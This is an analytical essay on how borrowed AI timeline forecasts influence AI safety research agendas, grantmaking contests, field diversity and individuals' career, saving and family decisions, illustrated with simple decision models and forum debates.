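A reader who borrows the AI Futures Project's dates can keep up with its revisions by changing a number, but research can't change direction so easily. A doctorate takes about five years and a new field takes longer, so people may still be working on a project years after the forecaster has revised the date that inspired it.

A forecast can affect research even if the researchers never hear it. In 2022 the Future Fund, the grantmaking body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, paid for some computer science professors to do research instead of teaching for a term. The professors treated this as an ordinary grant and didn't look into the beliefs behind it, Shazeda Ahmed, who studies the AI safety community, told Hendrix (2024) in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*. Only the funder has to defer to a forecaster for the forecast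 to influence research this way, as long as the researchers want the money.

The influence of forecasts on a whole field is much harder to measure. *Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 2,182 peer-reviewed papers on AI safety from 2020 to 2025 and found that three topics made up 72% of them. Interpretability accounted for 35%, red-teaming (attacking models to find their weaknesses) for 19% and alignment training for 18%. Hardly any papers dealt with catastrophic risks, the field's main stated reason for existing.

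Such concentration can arise without deference, since current models are easy to experiment on and machine learning conferences favor results that can be scored. The count also leaves out forum posts, where much of the writing about catastrophe appears. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, does blame deference for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability. Transformer reports that he called the surge "misguided" and attributed it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers close to them. Two academics in the same article instead attributed it to students' need for advisers and funders' need for people to fund.

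### A study of the field's culture

The most detailed attempt to describe how ideas spread in AI safety is by Ahmed, Jazwinska and colleagues (2024), in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. They treat the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge, and ask what keeps it going. The study is an ethnography, so it relies on observing what people do and write rather than on experiments or statistics. It examines four sites:

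- web forums and career advice
- AI forecasting
- AI safety research papers
- prize competitions

Ahmed and colleagues' main finding is that recruiting people and producing knowledge reinforce each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book on superintelligence, and follows the forums. The student takes a job building language models and spends evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. A forecast could spread this way if a newcomer first meets it as a reason to join, later relies on it to choose a project, and eventually passes it on to the next newcomer.

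*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) highlights two other observations from the study: the community depends heavily on trust and reputation, and a fairly small group has a large influence on policy. It recommends that researchers publish their materials and document their tests so that outsiders can challenge a claim without belonging to the network.

The study can't show that forecasts cause people to choose particular research. People who already expect transformative AI are more likely to join a field that prepares for it, so members could agree about the future without having persuaded each other. Ahmed and colleagues also deliberately left out parallel communities, so we can't tell from their work whether AI safety is more uniform than AI ethics or any other small field.

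The collapse of FTX is hard to use as a test of how much the community depended on money, because FTX went bankrupt in the same month that OpenAI released ChatGPT. A surge in public interest in AI may have made up for the lost grants. Ahmed began the work in 2022 because Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune seemed about to spread the community's ideas much further. She remembers asking her co-authors what the point would be if the community had dissolved a year later, but by 2024 she thought it was bigger than ever.

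Ahmed also openly criticizes the field. In UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed*, she says that work towards AGI gets far more money than work on the everyday harms of AI, and worries about philanthropists who pay for journalists' places in newsrooms. Her paper appeared in a special issue whose authors, according to one of its editors, reviewed each other's work. Critics dislike a similar habit in AI safety. Readers should know this before deferring to the paper's observations, though it doesn't make them wrong.

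There is also evidence that the community is less uniform than the term "epistemic community" suggests. The specialists interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* disagreed about which danger matters most. A handful objected to the project because they thought people in AI safety already spend too much time on theories about how their work will help.

### A prize for changing a funder's mind

Prize competitions, one of the four sites, include a funder's attempt to invite challenges to its own assumptions. In September 2022, Nick Beckstead published three probabilities behind the Future Fund's grants in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* and offered money to anyone whose analysis changed them enough. He wrote that better answers could redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

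| Claim | Estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or permanently lose most of their potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 2100 | 60% | 30% | No prize |

The smaller thresholds didn't require overwhelming evidence. Lowering a forecast from 15% to 7% takes evidence that is about 2.3 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, while raising it from 15% to 75% takes evidence that is 17 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false.

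Beckstead said the estimates were his own and that he thought of them as fair betting odds rather than the output of a model, but he had relied a good deal on other people's models. On the risk, he was sympathetic to Joe Carlsmith's six premises, though he found the resulting probability somewhat low. His view of how much computation AGI would need was close to Ajeya Cotra's. Both reports came from Open Philanthropy. A researcher who saw two large funders with similar estimates might have taken this as confirmation, even though Beckstead had partly borrowed his from Open Philanthropy.

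The fund tried to make the contest fair. A panel of superforecasters would review a selection of entries and could recommend prizes that the fund had refused. But the judges didn't promise to read every entry. They expected to rely partly on people they trusted to point out which entries deserved attention, so a critic from outside the community would have had to impress some of its members first.

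Commenters objected that the prize rewarded the wrong kind of work. Beckstead had listed the possibility that the fund was right about AI's importance but should be focusing on entirely different aspects of the problem. Anyone who proved this without shifting one of the three probabilities would win none of the large prizes. One commenter who worked in the field thought that even a drop from 15% to 7% would barely change the need for solutions, and that the money should have gone to finding them.

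The forum user Emrik added that large prizes would draw people away from solving problems and into forecasting them, even though solving alignment would change the first probability more than any essay. Another user replied that the information was worth a lot to a fund that might move nearly all its money into AI if the risk turned out to be very high. Emrik soon became less sure how much the original objection mattered. The objection seems strongest when a funder would make the same grants whether the probability was 7% or 35%, and the fund never said which grants it would have changed.

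Nobody found out whether the prize would have worked, because FTX filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. The Future Fund's staff resigned, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes would probably never be paid.

Open Philanthropy (2023) then ran a smaller contest, with $225,000 in prizes, partly so that people who had started essays for the first one would publish them. *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) reports 135 submissions. Most of the six winners argued for later dates or lower risk. One inferred from financial markets that investors didn't expect transformative AI within 30 years, and another put the chance of deceptive AI arising by default below 1%.

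Open Philanthropy also gave the Forecasting Research Institute $75,000 for its 2022 tournament, calling the results the best recent challenge to its views on AI. Rewarding its critics was a good sign, but Open Philanthropy didn't say in the announcement whether any judges changed their probabilities. The winners also didn't warn against underestimating how fast AI would improve, which was the mistake forecasters would regret most over the next three years.

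### Why a field needs people on unlikely ideas

Even a correct forecast can lead to bad research choices if everyone acts on it in the same way. The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) that a community does best when it divides its researchers among several approaches, but that if each researcher picks the most promising approach, they will all choose the same one.

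Take 40 researchers and two approaches to a problem, of which at most one can work. Approach A has a 60% chance of being the right one and B has a 30% chance. If n people work on the right approach, they find the solution with a probability of n / (n + 10), so each extra person adds less than the one before. The community's chance of success with n people on A is

0.6 × n / (n + 10) + 0.3 × (40 − n) / (50 − n)

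If all 40 choose A, this is 48%. The best split, with 25 on A and 15 on B, gives about 61%.

Kitcher argued that ambition can lead researchers to divide themselves between approaches nearly as well as a wise planner would divide them. Suppose each researcher wants credit, and the people on the successful approach share it equally. Someone on a crowded approach can expect only a small share, so people move from A to B until the expected share is the same on both. That happens with 30 on A and 10 on B, which gives the community a 60% chance of success, almost as good as the best split. Michael Strevens extended the argument in 2003 to science's "priority rule", under which the first person to make a discovery gets nearly all the credit. He argued that this rule tends to distribute researchers efficiently, because society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing.

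All 40 researchers in this example agree about the odds, but they still spread out because an unpopular approach offers a larger reward per person. A shared forecast therefore doesn't have to produce identical research. If a single funder pays only for A, that reward disappears and the community is back at 48%, however ambitious its members are.

AI safety may also lack the kind of credit that Kitcher's researchers compete for. Nobody can yet confirm that a method will control a system far more capable than today's, so work that respected people find promising gets much of the credit. A researcher working on B has to wait for those people to change their minds, and may run out of money before they do.

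### When sharing results does harm

In 2007, the philosopher Kevin Zollman used a model to show that sharing results as quickly as possible can make a group of researchers less reliable. In his model, each researcher repeatedly chooses between an established method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They use whichever they currently think is better, then update their beliefs using their own results and those of the researchers they are connected to.

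If everyone comes to think a new method is worse, nobody tries it again, so no new evidence can correct them. In Zollman's simulations, groups in which everyone shared results with everyone else agreed fastest, but they also settled on the worse method more often than groups in which each person heard from only two others.

A simplified version of the model shows why. Ten researchers start out 80% confident that a new method is better than the old one, which works half the time. If the new method is better, it works 60% of the time, and if it is worse, 40%. Each failure therefore multiplies the odds that it is better by 2/3, and each success multiplies them by 3/2. Someone who starts at 80% will give up when failures outnumber successes by four. If the method is better, the chance that this ever happens is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%.

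If the ten take turns and announce every result immediately, they always hold the same opinion, and there is a 20% chance that all of them abandon the better method for good. If they work separately, two of the ten will give up on it on average, but the chance that all ten do is about one in 11 million. When they finally compare results, the eight who carried on will almost certainly have enough evidence to persuade the other two to return to the better method.

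Zollman's later paper, *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), describes a medical case that looks similar. In 1954 a study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, and most doctors stopped looking for a bacterial cause of ulcers. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall found one in the 1980s.

The result is less general than it first seemed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, reran the model with a wider range of settings. Sharing less helped only when the problem was hard, meaning that the group was small, the two methods were nearly equally good, or each researcher had few results to report. Otherwise, full sharing was about as reliable and much faster. In the example above, if each of the ten researchers ran 100 trials before sharing, the chance that their 1,000 combined results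 would mislead the group would be less than one in a billion.

Parts of AI safety are probably in the range where sharing can hurt, because few people work on any one approach and a failed experiment may be weak evidence of whether the idea behind it would work on later models. But less sharing also slows learning, and a field that expects superhuman AI researchers in 2027 has little time to let groups work separately. A borrowed timeline can therefore determine how much a field explores as well as what it explores.

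The group also does better in the model than it would under deference, because the model's researchers share their data, while people who defer mostly pass on conclusions. If a respected researcher says that an approach is hopeless, everyone else may drop it without anybody having run a trial.

### Planning for early or late AI

The main practical dispute about dates is how much of the field's effort should go to projects that produce results soon. Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines* recommends planning for the whole range of credible dates. Ord thinks governments and universities do too little to prepare for early AI, but he suspects that people already working on AI risk have gone beyond hedging against it and are betting on it. He admits he can't be sure, because he can't see everyone's work.

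Ord's favourite examples are projects that seemed too slow when they started. About ten years ago, Allan Dafoe told him he was trying to found a field called "AI governance", and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of people, and governments compete for them. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared that AGI was too close.

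Ord estimates that a new book would take about five years to have much effect and that there is a one in five chance of transformative AI before then, so the book's expected value is 80% of what it would otherwise be. He guesses that if someone's best project takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be their best option about half the time after they allow for AI arriving early.

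Slow projects also suit a world different from today's. By 2035, China may have built its own chip industry, the leading AI companies may have changed, and unemployment may have made voters angry about AI. Research tailored to today's companies and politicians would then lose much of its value, while a field or an organisation could adapt to the changes.

Ryan Greenblatt agreed with many of Ord's points but thinks most people should focus on short timelines. He gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. He also thinks each unit of work does more good if AI arrives soon, because the world will have changed less, so people can aim their work better, and because the danger will probably be greater. He expects work designed for early AI to remain useful if AI comes late, and thinks the reverse is less often true.

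Greenblatt's conclusion depends on the date, the extra leverage and the usefulness of the work if AI comes late. Let p be the chance that AI arrives within five years. A project aimed at early AI is worth L if AI arrives by then and t if it doesn't. A slow project is worth nothing in the first case and 1 in the second. The early project is better if

L > (1 − p)(1 − t) / p

At Ord's 20%, and with t = 0, early work has to be more than four times as valuable as slow work. If it keeps half its value when AI comes late, twice is enough. At Greenblatt's 50%, those figures fall to one and one half, so early work wins even without any special leverage. (Ord and Greenblatt were forecasting different milestones, so some of the gap between 20% and 50% isn't disagreement.)

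A whole field doesn't have to choose one or the other. If each doubling of the money spent on either kind of project adds the same amount of value, and early work is useless when AI comes late, the best share for early work is

pL / (pL + 1 − p)

With L = 3, that is 43% at Ord's probability and 75% at Greenblatt's. Both budgets leave some money for slow projects. Leverage falls as more people act on it, so a donor who follows Greenblatt's advice should check how many others already have.

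People disagree about which AI timelines the field is betting on. One commenter told Ord that most research on problems other than alignment implicitly assumes long timelines, because almost none of it explains how to solve those problems if AI comes soon. The commenter wanted more effort put into slowing AI down. Greenblatt was most sympathetic to the objection that much of the work should aim to make the future better rather than merely survivable, since that may have more effect when timelines are long.

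The AI Futures Project's November forecasts support Greenblatt's side. Anyone who agrees with them has good reason to start fewer five-year projects, though Zvi Mowshowitz's advice to keep a fallback applies to funders too.

### Projects that funders set aside

TsviBT believes that short timelines have already shut out work on raising human intelligence, which some people hope would produce researchers better able to solve alignment. He recalls discussing this work with more than five funders close to effective altruism, LessWrong or work on existential risk. He says they all replied that it didn't matter because "timelines short".

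This is one person's recollection of private conversations about research he wants funded. The funders may have had other reasons, such as ethical doubts or fear of controversy, and given the politest one. Finding out how common the attitude is would require a survey of funders or access to their internal notes.

Still, a short median doesn't justify the answer by itself. If the method worked by selecting or altering embryos, the first people to benefit would start their careers around 2050. Even the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord examined gave dates after 2050 a chance of more than 10%. A project that is useful only in that case keeps about a tenth of its value, so it has to be roughly ten times as good as the alternatives. Funders could reasonably decide that the research doesn't meet that demanding standard, but they would first have to estimate how good it is.

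Yudkowsky has made the opposite complaint about Open Philanthropy, that it spent money as though AI were far away. Both complaints could be true of different years.

### Whether forecasting deserves the money

In 2026 an argument began over whether effective altruists should fund forecasting at all. Marcus Abramovitch, who had been the top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold for about a year, wanted them to stop. He estimated that they had spent nearly $100 million on it, and said he knew of no result from forecasting comparable to getting hundreds of millions of hens out of cages or saving about 200,000 lives with malaria nets.

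He thought forecasters had started with a tool and then looked for problems to solve with it, as cryptocurrency enthusiasts had. If the tool were useful, he argued, donors would spend most of the money on answering important questions rather than on more platforms. He thought the funding continued for cultural reasons, because forecasting is a game that suits effective altruists and lets them feel productive while they move a probability from 57% to 53%.

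Josh Rosenberg, the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, replied that he shared many of these concerns. He had been disappointed by how badly both experts and superforecasters predicted AI's progress, and said the institute was now trying to identify the people who predict it best. But he noted that forecasts about AI already influence careers, company policies and public debate, whether or not anyone checks them. He thought a small fraction of the money was worth spending to find out whose forecasts deserve trust.

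A funder could test that claim with a break-even calculation. If it has $200 million to spend on AI and puts $10 million into forecasting, the remaining $190 million has to do about 5% more good than it otherwise would. A forecast might achieve this by redirecting one large grant, but not if it only confirmed existing plans.

Rosenberg's clearest public example of a forecast changing a grant programme involves Coefficient Giving. Forecasters in the institute's 2022 tournament predicted that AI would soon reach the top of most existing benchmarks, and the tournament showed that scores on them wouldn't resolve the disagreement about AI's effects. Coefficient Giving then invited proposals for better benchmarks and cited the tournament. Rosenberg says the funder told the institute that the results had helped to inspire the programme. Coefficient Giving is also one of the institute's main backers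 and, as Schukraft notes, recommended $6.3 million for its research in December 2022, so its view of the tournament isn't fully independent.

Most of the other evidence is confidential. Rosenberg says the institute has influenced AI companies' safety policies and advised senior American security officials, but he can share the details only with its funders, so everyone else has to take the value of forecasting on trust. Abramovitch answered that people whose jobs depend on forecasting should expect to overrate it. Another reader thought Rosenberg's defence relied mostly on its examples about AI, and concluded that donors should compare the institute with other AI safety projects instead of treating forecasting as a separate cause.

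Another critic doubted that this influence was a good thing. The tournament's superforecasters had put the risk of human extinction from AI below 1%. The critic considered that estimate absurd and argued that companies that listened to the superforecasters might have adopted weaker safeguards. Rosenberg replied that the institute's work with companies had mostly concerned biological and cyber risks, where superforecasters and specialists largely agree.

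## What borrowed forecasts do to careers and life plans

A foundation that acts on the wrong forecast can change its grants the following year. Someone who leaves university at 20 because of a forecast, or decides at 35 not to have children, may find it much harder to change course. Many people who make these decisions hear the forecast from a careers adviser, a video or a friend, and never look at the model that produced it.

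### The advice from 80,000 Hours

80,000 Hours has ranked AI risk as its top problem since 2016, but for years it also researched many other kinds of career. In *We’re shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), it announced that it would concentrate on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. It kept its old articles on other subjects online but planned hardly any new ones. It called the change a bet that might not pay off, and said it still didn't think everyone who wants to do good should work on AI.

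80,000 Hours first wrote that AGI was plausible by 2030. After January 2026 it changed this to "within the next decade" and added a footnote saying it now thought AGI was more likely to arrive between 2030 and 2035 than by 2030. It gave neither period more than a 50% chance. The strategy didn't have to change, because a substantial chance of AGI within ten years supports it almost as well. But a reader who remembered only "AGI by 2030", and changed careers because of it, would have had to go back and find the footnote to learn how the forecast had changed.

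The organisation suggests that readers check whether their actions fit their "best-guess timelines". Many readers don't have their own timeline, so they will probably use their adviser's, which may also be borrowed. In an interview with Qureshi (2026) on 7 May, Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours recalls his shock in February when many of the people he considered the best AI forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI would take over AI research that year. He also cites Jack Clark of Anthropic, who put the chance at 60% by the end of 2028. Listeners who adopt these figures are also relying on Todd's judgement of who forecasts well.

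Todd plans around three scenarios. AGI could arrive by about 2030, bottlenecks could delay the automation of AI research until the early 2030s, or progress could stall for decades. The later AGI arrives, the more worthwhile it is to build "career capital", the skills, contacts and reputation that make someone more useful later. He thinks established people can concentrate on the earliest scenario but most young people should aim somewhat later, and he warns against acting as if nothing beyond the next three years matters.

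### AI 2027 as a first video

80,000 Hours began making long videos in 2025, and its first was about AI 2027. *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025), which it sent to a newsletter with over 500,000 subscribers, recommended the video to anyone considering a career in reducing AI risk and linked to career advice.

AI in Context had expected its video to get between 15,000 and 50,000 views. *Retrospective and Learnings from AI in Context's First Two Videos* (ChanaMessinger, 2025) reports that it had 8.9 million by December. It passed 10 million the following March. ChanaMessinger thinks this is partly because people keep watching a story to find out how it ends. But a story also needs a date for each event, so it is a poor way to convey its authors' uncertainty about timing.

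Some viewers found the video too speculative, and one critic objected mainly that it didn't make an argument. Without one, viewers can only defer to the forecasters or ignore them. An Effective Altruism Forum user showed the video to some friends, who dismissed the whole channel as AI hype. The team seems to have had doubts too. ChanaMessinger and Floyd (2026) wrote in *New Video*, a post announcing a later video, that the first two had been "circling around the central message".

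Nobody on the team knows how many viewers changed their plans, and ChanaMessinger says the team lacks good data on who watches and on whether the videos affect what people do. The average view lasted about nine minutes, or 29% of the video. She guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the 80,000 Hours website, which would make the video's 1.4 million viewing hours worth between about 4,700 and 470,000 reading hours.

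### People who have changed their plans

Some people had rearranged their lives around AI before AI 2027 was published. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) describes Joshua Clymer, a Columbia University student who took a gap year to work at the Center for AI Safety and didn't expect to return. A colleague there had left Stanford. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, wasn't paying into his 401(k) retirement account because he wanted money he could reach quickly in a disaster. The economist Anton Korinek and his wife Sharon weren't saving for their children's college.

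Clymer's reasons included seeing what GPT-4 could do. He thought AI would very probably replace most jobs within two decades. That forecast alone left plenty of time for two more years of study, but he also wanted to work on safety while he could still help prevent a catastrophe.

In November 2026, Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* relayed Business Insider's interviews with six AI safety specialists. Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen* adds details about their savings and families.

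| Person | Estimate of the risk | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | 99.9% chance of extinction within a century unless humanity changes course | Saves as much as he can for retirement |
| Zvi Mowshowitz | About 70% chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime | Still plans for retirement |
| David Krueger | Over 50% chance of extinction, possibly within five years | Doesn't plan his pension, has turned down well-paid AI jobs and chose not to have children |
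| Nate Soares | Over 50% chance of extinction within ten years | Hasn't paid into his pension for about ten years |
| Adam Gleave | 15% chance of catastrophe or extinction over several decades | Saves more, in case AI makes it hard to earn a living |
| Andreas Kirsch | A catastrophe on the scale of Covid-19 is quite likely within five years without precautions | Has changed nothing |

Their estimates of the risk don't determine what they do with their money. Yampolskiy explains that if the 0.1% chance comes true, he would rather not be poor.

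A simple model of saving shows how far that argument goes. Suppose a person divides their income between working life and an equally long retirement, and the benefit of spending in each period grows with the logarithm of the amount. If s is the chance of living to spend the savings, the best share to save is

s / (1 + s)

Someone certain to reach retirement should save 50%, and someone with an even chance should save 33%, so a 50% risk of extinction cuts saving by only a third. At a 0.1% chance, the share falls to about a thousandth. Yampolskiy's estimate covers a century, though, so much of the risk may come after the saver retires. Saving nothing makes sense only if survival is very unlikely or if money will be useless to the survivors.

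These reports show that some people have made such choices, but not how many. Suppose five million people saw the AI 2027 video and one in 10,000 of them left a degree or stopped saving because of it. That would be 500 people. At a rate of one in 100,000, it would be 50. A reporter could find six such people in either case. To measure the effect, researchers would need to ask a random sample of viewers about their plans before the video and a year later, and compare their answers with those of similar people who never saw it.

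### Whether to act on a flawed model

titotal's critique of AI 2027 ended with an objection to people taking "shoddy toy models" seriously and basing life decisions on them. titotal claimed to have seen this happen but gave no examples. The faults in the model were real, but it doesn't follow that the people who acted on it chose badly.

One reply came from an Effective Altruism Forum user who works on AI governance and found titotal's technical criticism excellent. The user argued that most people do almost nothing about AI, so those who responded to AI 2027 were probably closer to a sensible plan than everyone else. To this user, saving less or putting off having children for a few years seemed a fair hedge, and a talented computer science student who left university for a safety nonprofit would be fine even if AI took decades.

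The user added that doing nothing is also a bet. Someone who stays in their job is relying on an unstated model in which the next ten years resemble the last ten. If short timelines are right, people who ignored them will have missed their chance to prepare for mass unemployment or to help prevent something worse.

How reversible these hedges are depends on the choice and how long it lasts. Someone who stops saving $10,000 a year for three years can catch up by saving an extra $2,200 a year for the next 25 years, assuming a 5% return. After a ten-year gap, they would need to save an extra $8,900 a year. Hendrycks may have kept his money in an ordinary account, in which case he gave up mainly the tax benefits. People who postpone having children may later find that they can't have them. When parents don't save for college and the forecast turns out to be wrong, their children bear much of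 the cost.

A student may also find it harder to return to university than to leave. In the forum thread *how do i plan my life in a world with rapid ai development*, one commenter strongly discourages almost anyone who wants an influential career from dropping out unless they have an excellent alternative. The commenter suspects degrees may become more valuable to employers because applicants who use AI will all do well on work tests.

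titotal had recommended plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty about AI. The governance worker doubted that such plans exist in policy. Someone who expects AGI in a few years might join a state government or work with the current administration right away. Someone who expects it in 30 years might spend a decade becoming an expert at a federal agency. Trying to do some of both could work badly in either case. This is a fair objection for people choosing between those two jobs, but it doesn't apply to everyone. Learning to manage people, for example, is useful on either timeline.

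Another forum user asked what better model people should use for their decisions. One person suggested using many models, including some in which progress slows or stops, and giving AI 2027 very little weight. Someone else rejected the idea that a bad model is better than none. They cited the economist Paul Samuelson's predictions that the Soviet economy would overtake America's, and a paper on government debt that politicians used to justify austerity before other researchers found a spreadsheet error in it.

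The first user replied that intuition is also a kind of model and shouldn't get special treatment, and noted that titotal hadn't given a probability for AGI by 2030. A person can't easily choose a plan that is robust to uncertainty without a rough idea of how likely each outcome is.

Both sides are partly right, because a person making one decision needs much less than a full forecast. They can often just work out how likely early AI would have to be to change the decision, then check whether any reasonable model gives a probability on the other side of that threshold.

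### Training first or starting now

Suppose a student wants to do as much useful safety work as possible before transformative AI arrives. They could start now and produce one unit of work a year, or train for five years, producing nothing, and then produce three units a year. Transformative AI is equally likely to arrive in four years or in 20.

If the student starts now, they produce 4 units in the early case and 20 in the late one, for an average of 12. If they train first, they produce nothing in the early case and 15 × 3 = 45 in the late one, for an average of 22.5. So training is much better, even with a 50% chance that it will be useless.

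Now suppose a year's work counts ten times as much in the early case, because few other people are prepared. Starting now gives 40 and 20, an average of 30, while training still gives 22.5, so starting now becomes the better choice, although the forecast hasn't changed.

In general, if p is the chance of early AI and L is how much more a year's work counts in that case, starting now is better when

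4pL + 20(1 − p) > 45(1 − p)

which simplifies to L > 25(1 − p) / 4p.

| Chance that AI arrives in four years | How many times more a year's work must count in that case for starting now to be better |
|---|---|
| 10% | 56 |
| 25% | 19 |
| 50% | 6.3 |
| 75% | 2.1 |

People who borrow a short timeline often also borrow the belief that working now has high leverage, since the same forecasters and advisers tend to offer both. They can check the timeline against METR's measurements as they come out, but nobody measures leverage. A student who copies "ten times" from a podcast may never learn that the right figure was three, even though the lower figure would make training the better choice.

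With tenfold leverage, the student should start now if the chance of early AI is above 38%. Corrections to AI 2027's simpler model lowered its chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from 55% to about 30%. That milestone differs from the one in the student's calculation, but a student who had used the original figure anyway would have left university because of the model's errors. With no extra leverage, the threshold is 86%, and the student would have stayed under either version of the model.

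The two-date example leaves out the dates in between. If every year counts equally, training is the better choice when AI arrives more than seven and a half years from now, because 3 × (7.5 − 5) = 7.5. Counting from December 2026, that is the middle of 2034, which falls within the 2030–2035 period in the 80,000 Hours footnote, so a student who borrows that forecast still has to decide which end of the period is more likely.

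The example also assumes that people who start now never improve. If they learn on the job and reach three units a year after ten years, they produce 10 + 30 = 40 units in the late case. Their average without extra leverage is 22, almost the same as for training first. Todd recalls that 80,000 Hours encouraged people to work on AI around 2016. Those who did are now often senior in nonprofits, safety teams and government, so starting early has also been a way to train. (He is remembering the ones who stayed, which makes the choice look better than it was on average.)

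Starting now also requires finding a job. Todd says that people can move into AI safety within months but that many of the jobs attract a lot of applicants. If the student has only a 50% chance of finding useful work before early AI arrives, their average from starting now falls to 20 at most, even with tenfold leverage, and training is again the better choice.

The choice is easier if the student can change course later. Suppose they start work now and learn after two years whether AI is near. If it is, they carry on and produce 4 units, or 40 with tenfold leverage. If it isn't, they go back to train for five years and then work for 13, which gives 2 + 39 = 41 units in all. Starting now therefore averages 40.5 units with tenfold leverage and 22.5 without it, compared with 22.5 for completing the training first. A student who trains first but leaves after two years if AI is near averages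 32.5 with tenfold leverage.

This supports taking a leave of absence rather than dropping out, if the university will hold the place. But the answer may still be unclear after two years, and a student who followed each of the AI Futures Project's revisions could have spent that time changing plans.

Todd applies a version of this calculation to a longer career. He guesses that someone who has spent ten years rising through government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate, but that each person's work has less leverage as more people join in. If leverage falls by 15% a year and AI has a 10% chance of arriving each year, ability has to grow by 1 / (0.85 × 0.9) − 1, or 31%, for next year's work to be worth as much as this year's. A tenfold gain over ten years is only 26% a year, but a hundredfold gain is 58%. People at the low end of his range should therefore aim for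 the earliest scenario, while those at the high end should keep building career capital.

### If the date passes

In the mid-2025 LessWrong post *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine asks the community to reconsider its focus on AI doom if the situation in January 2028 feels much as it did when the post appeared. Valentine compares this to a stop-loss order, an investor's advance instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. The investor decides while calm, because it is easy to find reasons to hold on when the price is falling.

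Valentine expected that if 2028 was uneventful, people would say timelines were slightly longer than they had thought but AGI was still close. They could also say that AI 2027 would have come true if its popularity hadn't changed what people did. Valentine wanted them to say beforehand what would count against the prediction. Valentine also suggested, less convincingly, that fear of AI may partly come from trauma in infancy. Several commenters on the post replied that this doesn't affect whether the danger is real.

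The first commenter objected that 2028 was too early. Most people they knew with fairly short timelines thought AGI was most likely to arrive between 2032 and 2037, so an uneventful 2028 would hardly be evidence against their forecasts. Valentine hadn't known this because he had mostly heard people worry about the next few years. Readers who learn about forecasts mainly from AI 2027 and its video could easily get the same impression.

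If 2028 begins without AGI, readers should lose more trust in a forecaster who gave it a higher chance of arriving by then. Suppose a reader is evenly split between trusting a forecaster and trusting a sceptic who gives AGI only a 2% chance by the end of 2027. If AGI hasn't arrived by then, the reader's trust in the forecaster falls from 50% to 43% if the forecast was 27%, and to 29% if it was 60%.

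Valentine's date has become a better test since the AI Futures Project's forecasters moved their dates for a superhuman AI researcher to 2027. If none arrives that year, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, people who deferred to those forecasters should trust their dates much less. But this would be weak evidence about the accuracy of forecasters who expected AGI in the mid-2030s, or about how dangerous AGI will be when it comes.

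Another commenter thought Valentine had the order backwards, and that people should relax more now and work harder as AI gets closer. This makes sense for someone with a long timeline, because few people can work at an emergency pace for ten years. The commenter accepted that it is poor advice for anyone who thinks the end is less than two years away.

### Stress and trust

Valentine argues that urgency suits a burning house but not one sinking into quicksand over decades, because frightened people get exhausted long before the danger arrives. One commenter knew a student who had planned to work on alignment, adopted the attitude that everyone must work at full speed or die, took on far too much and had a breakdown. Others said their mood had little to do with timelines, including one who had been working about as hard as possible since 2015 and would continue if AGI came five years sooner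 or 15 years later. But another was relieved when their timelines lengthened by about a year, and the earlier dates forecast in 2026 will have been bad news for anyone who feels the same way.

These stories can't show whether the forecasts harm people's mental health in general. Anxious people may be more drawn to predictions of disaster, and people who cope well may write about it less. A commenter suggested using a standard mood questionnaire or heart-rate data from smartwatches to test whether people feel worse after becoming convinced of the risk. Todd says he feels less stressed when he is doing what he can, so the effect may also depend on whether people find something useful to do.

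Forecast dates that are wrong, or only seem wrong, can also damage trust in people who never gave them. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users in August 2025, some American officials judged the whole field by it. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes David Sacks, then the Trump administration's adviser on AI, as saying that the "Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan said that the idea of imminent AGI had been "effectively proven wrong".

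One disappointing product in 2025 was weak evidence against forecasts with medians of 2028 or later, and progress has since sped up. But people who have only heard "AGI in 2027" can't be expected to know the medians. One of Valentine's commenters had expected many people to conclude that the whole field had confidently predicted early dates. The commenter still thought it reasonable to give those dates more attention, because they call for action sooner, but offered to help correct the impression by working with anyone who wanted to write scenarios like AI 2027 for later dates.
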